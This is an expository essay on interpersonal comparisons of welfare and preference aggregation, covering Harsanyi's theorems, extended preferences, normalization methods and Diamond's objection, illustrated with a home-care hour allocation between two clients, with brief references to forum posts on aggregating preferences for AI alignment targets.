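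Harsanyi expected every well-informed observer to give the same answers. He reasoned that people's preferences have causes, such as their biology and upbringing, and that people subject to the same causes should have the same preferences. Observers who take account of everything that made Ana and Ben as they are should therefore rank their lives the same way. He defended a similar assumption about welfare as good scientific method. He called it a "completely gratuitous hypothesis" to suppose a hidden difference between two people who are alike in every relevant way that we can observe.

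Each step has met objections. The philosopher John Broome replied that the causes of a preference are different from its object. Dora can include Ben's upbringing in her description of his life, but her own upbringing still affects how she ranks that life. Her attitude to risk may also distort the coin-toss comparison. If she is cautious, she might accept being Ben for certain instead of the coin toss, even though his welfare is well below halfway.

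A deeper difficulty is that Dora can't become Ana or Ben. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. She could perhaps have been a queen or a playwright, but nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC, so she is ranking impossible situations.

Adler considers several repairs. Sue could treat the two lives as stories about "me", but people often prefer a tragic story to a happy one even when they would much rather live the happy life. She could imagine not knowing who she is, but then she wouldn't know where her own preferences came from. Or she could compare only what each life feels like from the inside. Adler objects that a "Fakespeare" who had all of Shakespeare's experiences, including his beliefs about his plays, but whose plays were junk would be worse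 off than Shakespeare. A hedonist can reject that example and still use this repair.

Extended preferences can also have nothing to do with welfare. In a society where one person has an income of $20,000 and another has $100,000, an observer who cares equally about everybody might be indifferent about which of them to be, because the society is the same either way. It would be odd to conclude that the two are equally well off.

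### When observers disagree

If observers rank lives differently, somebody has to combine their rankings into a single ranking of who is better off. Arrow's theorem seems to rule this out, but some of its requirements don't fit this case. For example, not every pair of lives needs to be comparable. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, drop that requirement and relax others, and still prove a damaging result. They keep Arrow's requirements that the method for combining observers' rankings respect unanimous judgements and ignore other lives when comparing two (independence). If life A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. The method must also treat people alike, though it may give each person extra say about their own life, and it must work for a wide variety of rankings.

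Any method that meets these conditions gives every observer a veto. If 999,999 people judge that Ana is better off than Ben and one person judges the opposite, the method does not count Ana as better off. In Greaves and Lederman's example, a single rational and informed person who thinks education makes a life worse would prevent an educated life from counting as better than a similar life without education. In any country of moderate size, hardly any two lives would be comparable.

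Greaves and Lederman advise supporters of extended preferences to give up independence. The Kemeny-Young rule, for example, does without it. The rule chooses the overall ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up across all observers. If only Ana's and Ben's lives were at issue, it would rank them as the 999,999 do. Greaves and Lederman offer the rule only as a starting point, because it ignores how strongly people prefer one life to another.

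They are less keen on scoring each life by its place in every observer's ranking. Anyone willing to rely on places in rankings could compare Ana's place in her own ranking with Ben's place in his, without observers. That would bring back the problem Hausman found with counting positions.

Voting theorists also object that people can gain by misreporting their rankings under methods that violate independence. Greaves and Lederman reply that they are asking what makes one person better off than another, so nobody is reporting rankings. A designer who surveyed real observers could not give that reply, because those observers would be reporting theirs.

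Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, conclude that extended preferences make more sense than critics had supposed, but for other reasons are not a promising way to defend the preference theory.

### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler keeps the observers but gives them a different task. Sue Dean now asks what she would want for Cleopatra if she cared only about Cleopatra, rather than imagining being her. For example, she might ask whether it would be better for Cleopatra to die of a snakebite or to spend her life in a Roman prison. Sue can do this without changing who she is. And because she is concerned only with Cleopatra, Sue's own moral and aesthetic preferences should not interfere.

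Comparisons between two people are harder, because Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler instead asks her to judge who is better off. This looks circular, since it explains welfare by judgements about welfare. Adler compares it to explaining redness by what looks red to normal observers, which is informative despite mentioning red. The analogy is reasonable, but Adler's approach gives up Harsanyi's hope of deriving comparisons from preferences alone. A sympathetic observer may also be paternalistic, for instance by giving Ben's health more weight than he does. Adler therefore offers a version in which each person's self-interested preferences determine what is better or worse for them.

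Adler does not expect the observers to agree. He tentatively proposes a pooling rule, under which Ana is at least as well off as Ben if every observer judges that she is. This rule gives every observer a veto, and Adler accepts that it leaves gaps where they disagree. If facts about welfare depend on what well-informed, sympathetic people would agree on, then perhaps there is no fact in those cases. Greaves and Lederman think the gaps would be so large that the account fails. Who is right depends partly on how much well-informed observers would still disagree, which nobody knows.

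### Comparing within a range

People who disagree about exactly how to compare two people's welfare may still agree on limits to the comparison. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question that can be answered without a precise scale. In 1970 Sen developed this idea into a method called partial comparability. A planner adds up people's welfare using weights known only to lie within some range, and ranks one outcome above another only if its total is higher for every choice of weights in that range.

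Suppose we know only that Ben's conversion rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 times Ana's. If the true ratio is k, his welfare from h hours is k × 10√h, and the utilitarian sum is largest when Ana gets 100/(1 + k²) hours. That is about 86 hours if k is 0.4 and about 74 if k is 0.6. Whatever the value of k in this range, giving Ana fewer than 74 hours produces a lower total than a 74/26 split, and giving her more than 86 produces a lower total than an 86/14 split.

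| Ben's conversion rate as a share of Ana's | Ana's hours, utilitarian sum | Ana's hours, equal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74 to 86 | 14 to 26 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 50 to 94 | 6 to 50 |
| Any positive number | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

The Pareto principle excludes none of the possible splits, but for a utilitarian, limiting k to between 0.4 and 0.6 excludes about seven-eighths of them. It also ranks many pairs of splits. For example, 80/20 beats equal hours throughout the range, but 95/5 beats equal hours only if k is below about 0.55. No two splits between 74/26 and 86/14 can be ranked, because the one that gives Ana more hours is better at one end of the range and the one that gives Ben more is better at the other.

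The columns for the two rules don't overlap in the second row. For a designer who knows this much about conversion rates, choosing between total and equal welfare would therefore do more to determine how to divide the hours than measuring Ben more precisely would. The Nash product gives 50/50 in every row.

Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions. He also argues that people can make at least some of these comparisons, because they already compare their own welfare at different times. Someone can remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than they do now, or save money for a time when they will need it more. A person who became disabled at 40 might similarly be able to say how much a given kind of help benefited them before and after. Memory is fallible, but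 such reports could narrow the range of plausible estimates.

### What an allocator can do with a range

The allocator can reject any split outside the range without further inquiry, but the designer needs a second rule for choosing among the splits inside it. That rule might keep the existing split if it is in the range, or choose the most equal split in the range, which is 74/26. A utilitarian could also choose 80/20 with little loss, because its total welfare, measured in Ana's units, is at most 0.4 below the best possible total, which is at least 107. But the choice matters much more to Ben, whose share could be anything from 14 to 26 hours.

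A range can also show which decisions need a person's attention. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the one place left on a physiotherapy course. The place would help Ana as much as going from 25 to 36 hours of care, a gain of 10 units. If it would help Ben as much as going from 0 to 9 hours, he gains between 12 and 18 units, and the allocator can give him the place. If it would help him as much as going from 25 to 49 hours, he gains between 8 and 12 units, which may be more or less than Ana's gain, so the allocator should refer the case to someone who can gather more evidence or take responsibility for the choice.

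*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) explores another approach, which is to treat the comparison as a random quantity and maximize expected welfare. The result then depends on the choice of unit. Suppose Ben's conversion rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 times Ana's. In Ana's units, his average rate is 0.5, and Ana gets 80 hours. In Ben's units, her rate is either 10 or about 1.1, the average is about 5.6, and she gets 97 hours. If the two equally likely rates are instead 0.4 and 0.6, Ana gets 80 hours using her units and 81 using Ben's, so the dependence on units is a serious problem only when the range is wide.

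Averaging also assumes that a true figure exists. Pivato distinguishes this view from the view that some comparisons have no answer. On the second view, more data would narrow the range only up to a point, and there would be no true figure to assign probabilities to.

A range set by a pooling rule is vulnerable to outliers. If one observer in a thousand put Ben's rate at 0.05 of Ana's, the utilitarian range for Ana would extend from 86 hours to almost 100. But when observers disagree only about this one number, their rankings are not varied enough for the veto theorem to apply. Majority judgements about who is better off then follow the median estimate and never form a circle. A designer can therefore use the median, or discard the most extreme estimates, as long as the survey asks about a single conversion rate and not about what makes a life go well.

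## Rescaling everyone's preferences to a common unit

A designer who can't tell whether Ben's conversion rate is half of Ana's or a tenth of it could normalize their utility functions instead of estimating the rate. Normalization rescales each person's utility function by a fixed formula so that the functions can be added. The formula uses only that person's own preferences, so nobody has to judge whether Ana gets more out of an hour than Ben does. Supporters defend normalization as a fair procedure that gives everyone equal influence over the result, but they disagree about what equal influence means.

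### Three formulas

Range normalization, the scale Hausman considered, scores each person's worst option 0 and their best 1. The scores in between come from choices about gambles. If Ana finds 25 hours of care as good as an even chance of 100 hours or none, 25 hours scores 0.5 for her. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) studies the rule that adds these scores across people and picks the option with the highest total.

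Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the rule with a case in which a change affects only two people. Suppose it would raise Ana's score by 0.2 and lower Ben's by 0.2. The change in score matters as much to each of them as a 20-percentage-point change in their chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. They argue that an impartial planner should then be indifferent to the change. They prove that adding this condition to Harsanyi's assumptions, which already lead to a weighted sum, makes the weights on the rescaled utilities equal.

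A point budget gives each person the same number of points, say 100, to divide among the options, with zero going to the option they like least. In 1970, Sen mentioned a version in which each person's scores add up to 1, to show that range normalization was not the only scale that could be considered fair.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prefer to give everyone's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean. They write mostly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treat each theory as a voter, but they think the method could also apply to people. A person who is indifferent between all the options scores them equally and so has no influence on the total. They therefore measure each person's influence by how far that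 person's scores are from being all equal. If we treat the scores as coordinates and measure this distance in a straight line, equal influence means equal variance.

Other measures of distance give other formulas. For example, using the largest single departure from the flat pattern gives range normalization again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore add a second argument, based on voting power. They argue that giving anyone's preferences slightly more weight should bring that person the same expected benefit, measured on their own rescaled scale. This also leads to variance normalization, but equalizing only each person's chance of changing the decision gives another formula. They tentatively recommend variance normalization.

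The formulas differ most for people whose preferences have unusual shapes. The table shows how much the gap between a client's best and worst plan counts when there are ten plans. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Client's view of the ten plans | Range | Variance | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one, indifferent among the other nine | 1 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Dreads one, indifferent among the other nine | 1 | 3.3 | 11 |
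| Likes five equally, dislikes five equally | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Under the point budget, a client who wants one particular carer has nine times the influence of a client who dreads one particular nursing home. Their preferences have the same structure, except that the first client singles out one option as best and the second singles out one as worst, so it is hard to see why their influence should differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's formula for this reason.

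They object to how range normalization treats people or theories that divide everything into two classes, as in the third row. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% sure of a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalization counts a lie under the second theory as being as bad as those ten billion lives under the first, so Sophie must tell a murderer the truth even if a lie would save her family.

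### What happens to Ben

Ana's welfare runs from 0 with no hours to 100 with all of them, so range normalization divides 10√h by 100, which gives √h/10. Ben's runs from 0 to 50, and dividing 5√h by 50 also gives √h/10. The two functions are now identical, and their sum is largest when Ana and Ben get 50 hours each. The other two formulas give the same split if the designer counts every possible split equally, because Ben's welfare is half of Ana's for the same number of hours and each formula cancels that factor.

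The rescaled functions don't show which client is disabled. At 50 hours each, Ana and Ben both score 0.71, so they look equally well off, although Ana's welfare is twice Ben's. Switching to maximin wouldn't help, because it would use the same scores and also give each client 50 hours. If Ben got the hoist that doubles his benefit from each hour, his rescaled function would stay the same and the allocator would register no improvement.

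Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their approach treats people as having the same capacity for welfare "even if they do not". Like Robbins, they regard this as an ethical principle. It is partly attractive because Ben no longer loses care for being harder to help. He gets 50 hours instead of the 20 he would get under the utilitarian sum. But it also rules out giving him extra hours because he is worse off, which is a strange restriction for a service that exists partly to help disabled people.

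Whether the restriction matters depends on what the rescaling is for. As an estimate of how Ana's welfare compares with Ben's, it is wrong in this example. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone could instead use rescaling as a rule of fairness that deliberately ignores the true comparison, or to reach an agreement when there is no true comparison. A home-care agency could defend either use, but it should not then describe the scores as measurements of need.

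### Options that nobody takes

Suppose the allocator adds a specialist residence to the list of options, which would raise Ben's welfare to 100 but use the whole budget and leave Ana with nothing. Ben's scale now runs up to 100 instead of 50, so his score from h hours falls to √h/20, and the best split of the hours goes back to 80 for Ana and 20 for Ben. That split has a total score of 1.12 and the residence scores only 1, so the allocator rejects the residence. Ben still gets 30 fewer hours than before, because the list now includes an option that would have been very good for him.

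Dhillon and Mertens accept this kind of dependence. They weaken Arrow's independence condition so that the strength of people's preferences can affect the result, arguing that we can see how strongly people prefer one option to another only by comparing both with other options. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but the dependence lets whoever writes an allocator's list of options change the split without changing anyone's answers.

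Variance normalization is less sensitive to one extreme option if the list of options is long, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give each option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would fix the scale once, using all the sets of options a decision-maker might face and weighting each set by its probability before any evidence arrives. They call this a broad method, as opposed to a narrow one, which rescales everyone for each decision.

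They prove that narrow methods can rank plans in a cycle. When only two plans are on the list, normalization makes the gap between them the same size for every client, so the method becomes a majority vote. Each of the three plans for Ana, Ben and Cara loses such a vote to one of the others. A narrow method also treats every decision as equally important to everyone who has a preference. If Ana slightly prefers visits at eight and Ben needs his at nine for his insulin, the result is a tie.

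A broad method avoids both problems, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it is much harder to use, since the designer must know roughly where each option falls among all possible ones. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not how people should decide. An allocator still needs a procedure for deciding, and the agency could approximate a broad method by setting each client's scale from one published list of standard care packages and keeping that scale for every later decision.

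### One great need and many small wishes

Normalization also treats a person with one intense concern like a person with many mild ones. Suppose Ana wants only pain relief at night, which would add 50 units to her welfare. Ben has ten small wishes, such as a choice of lunch, each worth 1 unit. Under range normalization, the pain relief scores 1 and each wish scores 0.1. The allocator therefore ranks relieving Ana's pain equally with granting all ten of Ben's wishes, although the relief would add five times as much welfare.

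Variance normalization does worse here. If each of the eleven things has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the rest, the pain relief scores 2 and the ten wishes together score 6.3. Ben's wishes tend to average out, so his welfare varies little from one option to the next, and the formula scales it up. Variance normalization looked better in Sophie's case because it reduced the influence of an all-or-nothing theory. But Ana's need for pain relief is also all-or-nothing, so the formula reduces its influence too, even though it is a serious need and not a rigid rule.

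A longer list of options would reduce the error. If it included severe pain for Ben as well as for Ana, his choice of lunch would take up only a small part of his scale, because he too would give up that choice to avoid the pain. The method works best when everyone's scale includes the same serious harms and those harms are about equally bad for everyone, but judging them equally bad is itself an interpersonal comparison.

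### Gaining by misreporting

Ana gains nothing by exaggerating all her numbers by the same factor, because the formula divides that factor out. This is an advantage over adding up whatever people report. But she can still gain by misreporting how her welfare rises with hours. If she claims that every hour is worth the same to her, her rescaled function becomes h/100. If Ben reports honestly, the sum is then largest when she gets 75 hours and he gets 25.

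Ben may learn to do the same. If each of them claims that 50 hours would meet all their needs and that any more would be worthless, neither can get more by changing their claim. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* analyzes this kind of game for people dividing several goods. It shows that the divisions they could reach by trading in a market with equal incomes are stable outcomes of the game, and gives conditions under which these are the only ones. So strategic clients may still end up with a division that is fair in the sense of equal purchasing power. But the allocator would have recorded claims chosen to get more hours, so the agency could not use its records to learn what care the clients need.

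According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, every normalization that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator is vulnerable to lying and can be affected by irrelevant options.

### People who want to hurt others

In the LessWrong forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) criticizes several proposals for an AI that would do what a group of people wants. He argues that variance normalization can give great influence to people who want to hurt others.

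Suppose, for example, that Ben cares about ten ordinary matters, each worth 1 unit to him and each with a 50% chance of going his way. He also cares about not being humiliated by his carers, which would be a loss of 10 units to him and happens in 1% of the possible outcomes. His neighbor Gus cares only about seeing Ben humiliated. After variance normalization, the humiliation counts as a loss of 5.4 for Ben and a gain of 10 for Gus, so if nobody else has a view, the allocator chooses to have Ben humiliated. This holds even if Gus would enjoy it only slightly, because the formula gives him as much influence as anyone else and all of it goes toward this one outcome.

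The objection seems sound, and it applies to more than variance normalization. Range normalization gives Gus a gain of 1 and Ben a loss of 0.5, so the total favors the cruelty. Other people's decency offers some protection, since a hundred bystanders who each put a weight of 0.1 on preventing the cruelty would reverse this result. But it offers little protection to a member of a minority whom most people dislike or ignore.

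One commenter on the post replied that developers are more likely to build AI that follows instructions, and would rather align it with their own goals than with everyone's. This makes the danger less likely for a superhuman AI that carries out humanity's combined wishes, but it isn't a defence of the formula. A home-care agency could more simply count only people's preferences about their own lives. Gus would then have no influence over how carers treat Ben, but the agency would also have to ignore Ana's wish that her sister be well looked after. A general-purpose AI that ignored all such wishes would leave out much of what people care about.

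### A unit from outside

Range normalization takes a unit from each person's own scale and treats these units as equal. Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* when something outside people's preferences can serve as a common unit for everyone.

Money can serve as a common unit when people's preferences are what economists call quasilinear. Suppose Ana's utility is the number of dollars she has plus an amount that depends on her care, and Ben's has the same form with a different amount for care. Ten more dollars then raise either person's utility by 10, however much money or care they already have. A utility difference of 10 therefore equals the value of ten more dollars for both.

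Caradonna and Raines generalize the dollar to a "virtual commodity", a rule for changing any outcome by a chosen amount, such that adding 2 units and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. It could be a physical good, an equal percentage increase in everything a person consumes, or a shift of probability from bad prizes to good ones. They define people's utilities as comparable if adding t units of some single virtual commodity always raises everyone's utility by exactly t.

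Some sets of utilities fail this test. If two people rank all outcomes alike but the planner represents one person's preferences by squaring the other's utilities, no common unit exists. A common unit also cannot exist if, at some outcome, no change would please everyone. For example, when Ana and Ben share exactly 100 hours, any hour one gains the other loses. A common unit is possible here only if the planner also considers larger and smaller budgets.

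Caradonna and Raines prove that when utilities pass their test, a planner who relies only on the comparisons the unit supports, and who otherwise meets conditions like Arrow's, must maximize the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers had to assume that unit comparisons were meaningful, and the new theory gives a reason to assume this in particular cases.

### How the unit decides the rule

The theory also connects three rules that look quite different, namely Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines consider gambles over money prizes, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prize. Any common unit that shifts probability in a fixed direction everyone likes leads to a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi derived. If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, the result is relative utilitarianism. A unit that raises the chance of every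 prize except the worst by the same percentage leads to the Nash product. When people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are these two kinds and mixtures of them.

Suppose a town could end up with no night-care service, a half service or a full one. Ana and Ben both like the full service best and no service least. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ana rates the half service 0.8 and Ben rates it 0.3. The town can have the half service for certain or take an even chance of the full service or none.

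| One unit is | Rule | Half service | Even chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from none to full | Relative utilitarianism | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Half service |
| Probability moved from none to half | Weighted sum | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.63 + 1.67 = 2.3 | Even chance |
| An equal percentage rise in the chances of half and full | Nash product | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | Even chance |

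Ana's and Ben's preferences don't change from row to row, and neither does the instruction to add up comparable utilities. (Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms.) The rows differ only in the unit, and that difference reverses the decision.

Caradonna and Raines leave the choice of unit to further economic or moral argument, and they don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel. Even in the quasilinear case, somebody has to decide that a dollar should count the same for a rich client as for a poor one. The theory can still rule out some methods. For instance, it shows that some common ways of adding up money measures of welfare lack a consistent unit.

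Requiring a common unit rules out very little in the original home-care case. Ana cares only about her hours and Ben only about his, so almost any pair of utility functions has a common unit once the budget can vary. If Ana's utility is 10√h and Ben's is 5√h, one unit at 50 hours each is a package of about 1.4 extra hours for her and 2.8 for him. If we rescale Ben's function to 10√h, the package is about 1.4 hours for each. The first package leads to 80 hours for Ana and 20 for Ben, and the second to 50 each. Choosing between them means deciding how many of Ben's hours should count as much as one of Ana's, which is the decision the designer hoped to avoid. Neither package shows whether Ana or Ben is worse off, because under the theory, the planner can add a different constant to each person's utility.

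## Maximising total welfare

It makes sense for an allocator to rescale people's preferences and add them up only if there is a reason to add them. Utilitarians long took adding for granted. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on everyone, but he gave no argument for summing, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi offered one in 1955. In his aggregation theorem, he starts from how people rank gambles and concludes that a planner should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

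### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility. That is, there are numbers for the possible outcomes such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability.
2. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, using a separate set of numbers.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

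Ranking by expected utility requires a condition called independence, which is unrelated to Arrow's. Suppose Ana prefers morning visits to evening ones. Then she must also prefer a coin toss that gives her morning visits on heads and no visits on tails to one that gives her evening visits on heads and no visits on tails, since the tosses differ only in what she gets on heads.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. It works for Ana and Ben if each cares only about their own hours and the budget can vary. If their formulas now describe how they choose among gambles, Ana finds 25 hours as good as a 50% chance of 100 hours and no hours otherwise, and Ben finds 36 hours as good as a 60% chance of 100 hours and no hours otherwise. The planner scores an outcome 0 if neither gets care, w if Ana gets 100 hours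 and Ben none, and v if Ben gets 100 hours and Ana none.

- Giving Ana 25 hours and Ben none is as good for each of them as a 50% chance of giving Ana 100. By the third premise the planner is indifferent too, so this outcome scores 0.5w. By the same reasoning, giving Ben 36 hours and Ana none scores 0.6v.
- Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana 25 hours and Ben 36, and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ana her 25 hours and Ben nothing, while tails gives Ben his 36 and Ana nothing. Either way, each of them has an even chance of the same hours, so both are indifferent and the planner must be as well.
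- The planner's expected score for the both-or-neither toss is half the score of giving them both their hours. For the other toss it is half of 0.5w plus half of 0.6v. Since these are equal, giving Ana 25 hours and Ben 36 scores 0.5w + 0.6v.

The same steps work for any number of hours, and the result is always w times Ana's utility plus v times Ben's, with each utility on a scale from 0 to 1. As stated, the third premise allows zero or negative weights. Harsanyi suggested a stronger version in a footnote. It adds that the planner prefers a gamble if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, which makes every weight positive. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, report that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, but later writers repaired it and the theorem stands.

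### The missing weights

The proof does not determine how large w is compared with v. A planner can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still choose any split of the 100 hours that gives both clients some care, because each such split is best for some ratio of w to v.

Hall and colleagues write that comparisons between people enter through the weights on each person's welfare. These weights are easy to overlook because a planner can always build them into the scales used to measure welfare. For example, doubling Ben's numbers and halving his weight changes no decision. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore state the conclusion as an unweighted sum, which holds for some choice of scales. Caradonna and Raines argue that the weights are not settled because preferences over gambles can be expressed in many common units, each of which implies its own weights.

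In an example from Peitler and Schlag, the way a planner measures people's gains determines which pricing policy maximises the total. A monopolist sells to equal numbers of students and adults. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. The total dollar value of consumers' gains is higher under the single price, at $82,500 compared with $71,250. If the planner instead rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, moving to the single price lowers a student's score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the sum is higher under separate prices. Peitler and Schlag prefer the rescaled sum. Harsanyi's theorem can't establish its equal weights, so they derive them from further conditions, including one that treats people alike.

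### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark deny that the theorem supports utilitarianism, even if the weights are settled. Harsanyi's numbers represent choices among gambles, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up welfare. Suppose each hour raises Ana's welfare by one unit and Ben's by half a unit, but both are cautious about risk. Each would take 25 hours for certain over a 49% chance of 100, and the square-root formulas describe their choices perfectly. Maximising the sum of 10√h for Ana and 5√h for Ben gives Ana 80 hours, but maximising total welfare gives her all 100.

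Greaves replies that nobody has shown that there is a fact, independent of how Ana ranks gambles, about how much her welfare rises with each hour, as this example assumes. We may know that 50 hours is better for Ana than 25, and that 100 is better still. But Greaves argues that before decision theory, the meanings of words like "happiness" and "well-being" did not determine how large the gaps between such levels were. Harsanyi chose one way to make those words precise, and Greaves thinks that anyone who calls this a confusion is only disagreeing about how to use the words.

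A hedonist who thinks pleasures have definite sizes will not accept this. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005), Weymark grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their related defense unsatisfactory on normative grounds. Other critics say it is arbitrary to add expected utilities when other numbers would represent the same preferences. Caradonna and Raines have more recently replied that when preferences vary enough, few of those other numbers have a common unit. But the ones behind the Nash product do, so the reply narrows the choice but doesn't settle it in Harsanyi's favor.

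An allocator that estimates welfare from people's choices among gambles may mistake differences in their attitudes to risk for differences in how much they benefit. Suppose it has 100 hours of care to divide between Ana and Ben, and every hour does as much for Ben as for Ana. Ana is cautious and Ben is neutral about risk, so their estimated utilities from h hours, on a scale from 0 to 1, are √h/10 and h/100. Maximising the equally weighted sum gives Ana 25 hours and Ben 75. Ben's attitude to risk seems a poor reason to give him 50 more hours of care than Ana. A designer who uses this method should at least check the estimates against some other evidence.

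### Gambles that everyone prefers

The proof requires the planner to be indifferent between a toss that gives both clients care or neither and a toss that gives care to exactly one. Someone who cares about equality might well prefer the first toss, since it never leaves one client better off than the other. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects that premises like Harsanyi's look harmless individually but together rule out every alternative to a straight sum. A commenter replied that the same could be said of any proof. That seems right, but the post still helps identify the third premise as the one an egalitarian should reject.

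*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act on everyone's combined preferences, warns that any rule other than maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare risks choices that everyone opposes. Suppose the agency can either give Ana and Ben 20 hours each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets a 100-hour place. The toss is worth 50 units of welfare to Ana on average, compared with 44.7 for the 20 hours, and 25 to Ben, compared with 22.4, so both prefer the toss. An allocator that maximises the expected welfare of whoever ends up worst off would refuse it, because the toss always leaves one of them with nothing.

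An egalitarian can answer that Ana and Ben agree only because neither knows who will lose. One of them certainly will, and that person would object if they knew. This answer seems better for a single decision that leaves somebody without care than for many small ones, where most people's gains and losses roughly even out. Relaxing the Pareto principle slightly doesn't help the egalitarian much either, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who violates it only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum.

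### The separateness of persons

The political philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Ana can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health next year, because she gets the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. If Ben loses 30 hours so that Ana can gain more, her gain does not compensate him.

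This objection applies more directly to another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which the planner imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, than to the aggregation theorem, which never merges people into one. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that equal weights follow "without any additional ethical postulates". A planner with an even chance of being Ana or Ben could choose the 80/20 split, with an average welfare of 55.9 and a risk of getting only 22.4, or the 20/80 split, with a certain 44.7. Harsanyi's planner chooses the 80/20 split because its average is higher. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would choose maximin.

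Any rule for dividing 100 hours will leave somebody with an uncompensated loss, however. Moving from 80/20 to 20/80, for example, halves Ana's welfare and gives her nothing in return. Maximising the sum is distinctive because it allows even the smallest gains to outweigh a large loss if enough people receive them. It would mean ending Ben's care altogether to provide a telephone reminder service that adds 0.05 units to the welfare of each of 1,000 clients. People who find that unacceptable have a real disagreement with utilitarians, and many of them give extra weight to the badly off instead.

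### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. In a version of his example, two patients need a kidney equally, have waited equally long and would benefit equally. If a patient scores 1 for getting the kidney and 0 for not getting it, giving it to either patient produces a total of 1, and tossing a coin produces an expected total of 1, so a planner who maximises the sum is indifferent among all three options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance. But a planner who is indifferent between the two patients violates independence by preferring a toss between them.

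Defenders of maximising total welfare can count the effects of unfairness as part of the outcome. A patient may resent being passed over without a chance, and a draft lottery that people regard as fair may improve recruits' morale. If so, a coin toss produces higher total welfare, and the example does not refute the theorem. This reply works when unfair selection causes harm, but not when the losing patient never learns how the hospital chose. And if defenders add a fairness score whenever the sum gives an unwelcome answer, they are no longer testing the premise.

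Another defense is that once the coin lands, the planner has to give the kidney to someone outright. If tossing a coin is better than doing that, the planner has the same reason to toss again, and would never allocate the kidney. Diamond's supporters can reply that the loser has already had a fair chance. This reply requires the planner to remember how the decision came about, as well as consider what can still happen. That isn't a great burden, because hospitals keep records.

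A lottery can also help people with conflicting goals reach agreement. One commenter on the forum post about combined preferences imagined two agents, one wanting to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples, who each have a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both would do better with a 50/50 lottery than by fighting, but giving the whole universe to one would leave the other worse off than fighting would. An AI that ranks gambles by expected utility can't strictly prefer the lottery to both of the certain outcomes, all paperclips and all staples.

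### Reading the weights off the planner's choices

If the planner is allowed to prefer a coin toss between two options to either one, an observer can infer from its choices how it compares people's utilities. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen assumes that individuals maximise expected utility, but that the planner must do so only where there is no trade-off between people. The planner may also prefer a mixture of two gambles to either one. Mononen shows that such a planner acts as if unsure how much weight to give each person, and judges each option by the set of weights that makes it look worst. The planner's choices are enough to work out both the weights and a common scale for everyone's utilities, provided that any redistribution of utility between people would matter to the planner in at least some situation.

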